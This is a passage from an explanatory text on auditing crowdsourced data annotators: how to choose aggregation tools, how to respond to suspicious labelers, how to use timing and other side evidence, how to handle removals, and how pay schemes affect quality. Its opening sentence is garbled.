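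*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) chose Crowd-Kit because it was better updated and maintained than rival tools. It used Crowd-Kit for Dawid–Skene, a variant of Dawid–Skene with one accuracy per annotator, GLAD, and M-MSR (the trimming method of Ma and Olshevsky). For MACE, it used a different implementation because the results were more stable. Two programs that fit the same model can therefore give different answers, so it is worth running both before flagging anyone. The comparison dates from 2024, so a new user should check when each tool was last updated.

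Fitting a model is only part of the audit. An analyst should expect to write some code for intervals, shared errors and planted annotators.

### Choosing between the four actions

| Action | When it fits | Cost if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the weight | The labels carry little information and nothing suggests intent | Some lost information |
| Collect more labels | The interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable accuracies | The price of the labels |
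| Human review | The annotator is below chance, belongs to a cluster or differs sharply on one topic | A reviewer's time, and some stress for the annotator |
| Removal | Several kinds of evidence agree, including some from outside the labels | A lost viewpoint, and perhaps someone's income |

Lowering an annotator's weight is the mildest response, and most of the models do it automatically for guessers. It does little against a camouflaged annotator, so a person should review any suspicious pattern on one topic. The reviewer should read the comparisons and ask the annotator to explain a few choices, because someone who misread the scale can usually explain the mistake.

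Fleisig and colleagues recommend using other evidence alongside the labels, such as the time spent on each item, past acceptance rates and test questions with known answers. Time is useful because someone who answers in three seconds can't have read two long responses. Acceptance rates are weaker evidence, as the Reddit project described earlier found.

Removing labels and dismissing a person are separate decisions. Someone who misunderstood the instructions for a week may have produced 200 useless labels and still be a good annotator. Removal based on labels alone should be rare, because the filters tested on known spammers did best when they removed only the lowest 2–4%. After any removal, the analyst should refit the model, because the removed labels affected the inferred truth and therefore the reliability estimates for everyone else.

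The developer should also keep the removed labels, with the reason for each removal. Without those labels, nobody can check later whether the filter removed the right people. When Fleisig and colleagues asked other researchers for unfiltered data, they found that spammers' responses had often been lost.

Developers can also use pay to improve work without flagging anyone. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a check with pay that rises in proportion to the annotator's score. In their model, as the number of checks n grows, both schemes approach the result the developer would get by observing quality directly. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n for proportional pay and 1/√(n ln n) for the bonus, so going from 100 checks to 1,000 cuts it about tenfold with proportional pay and about fourfold with the bonus. If the score measures only consistency, though, annotators can earn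 full pay by following any fixed rule, so the score should include some reference questions.
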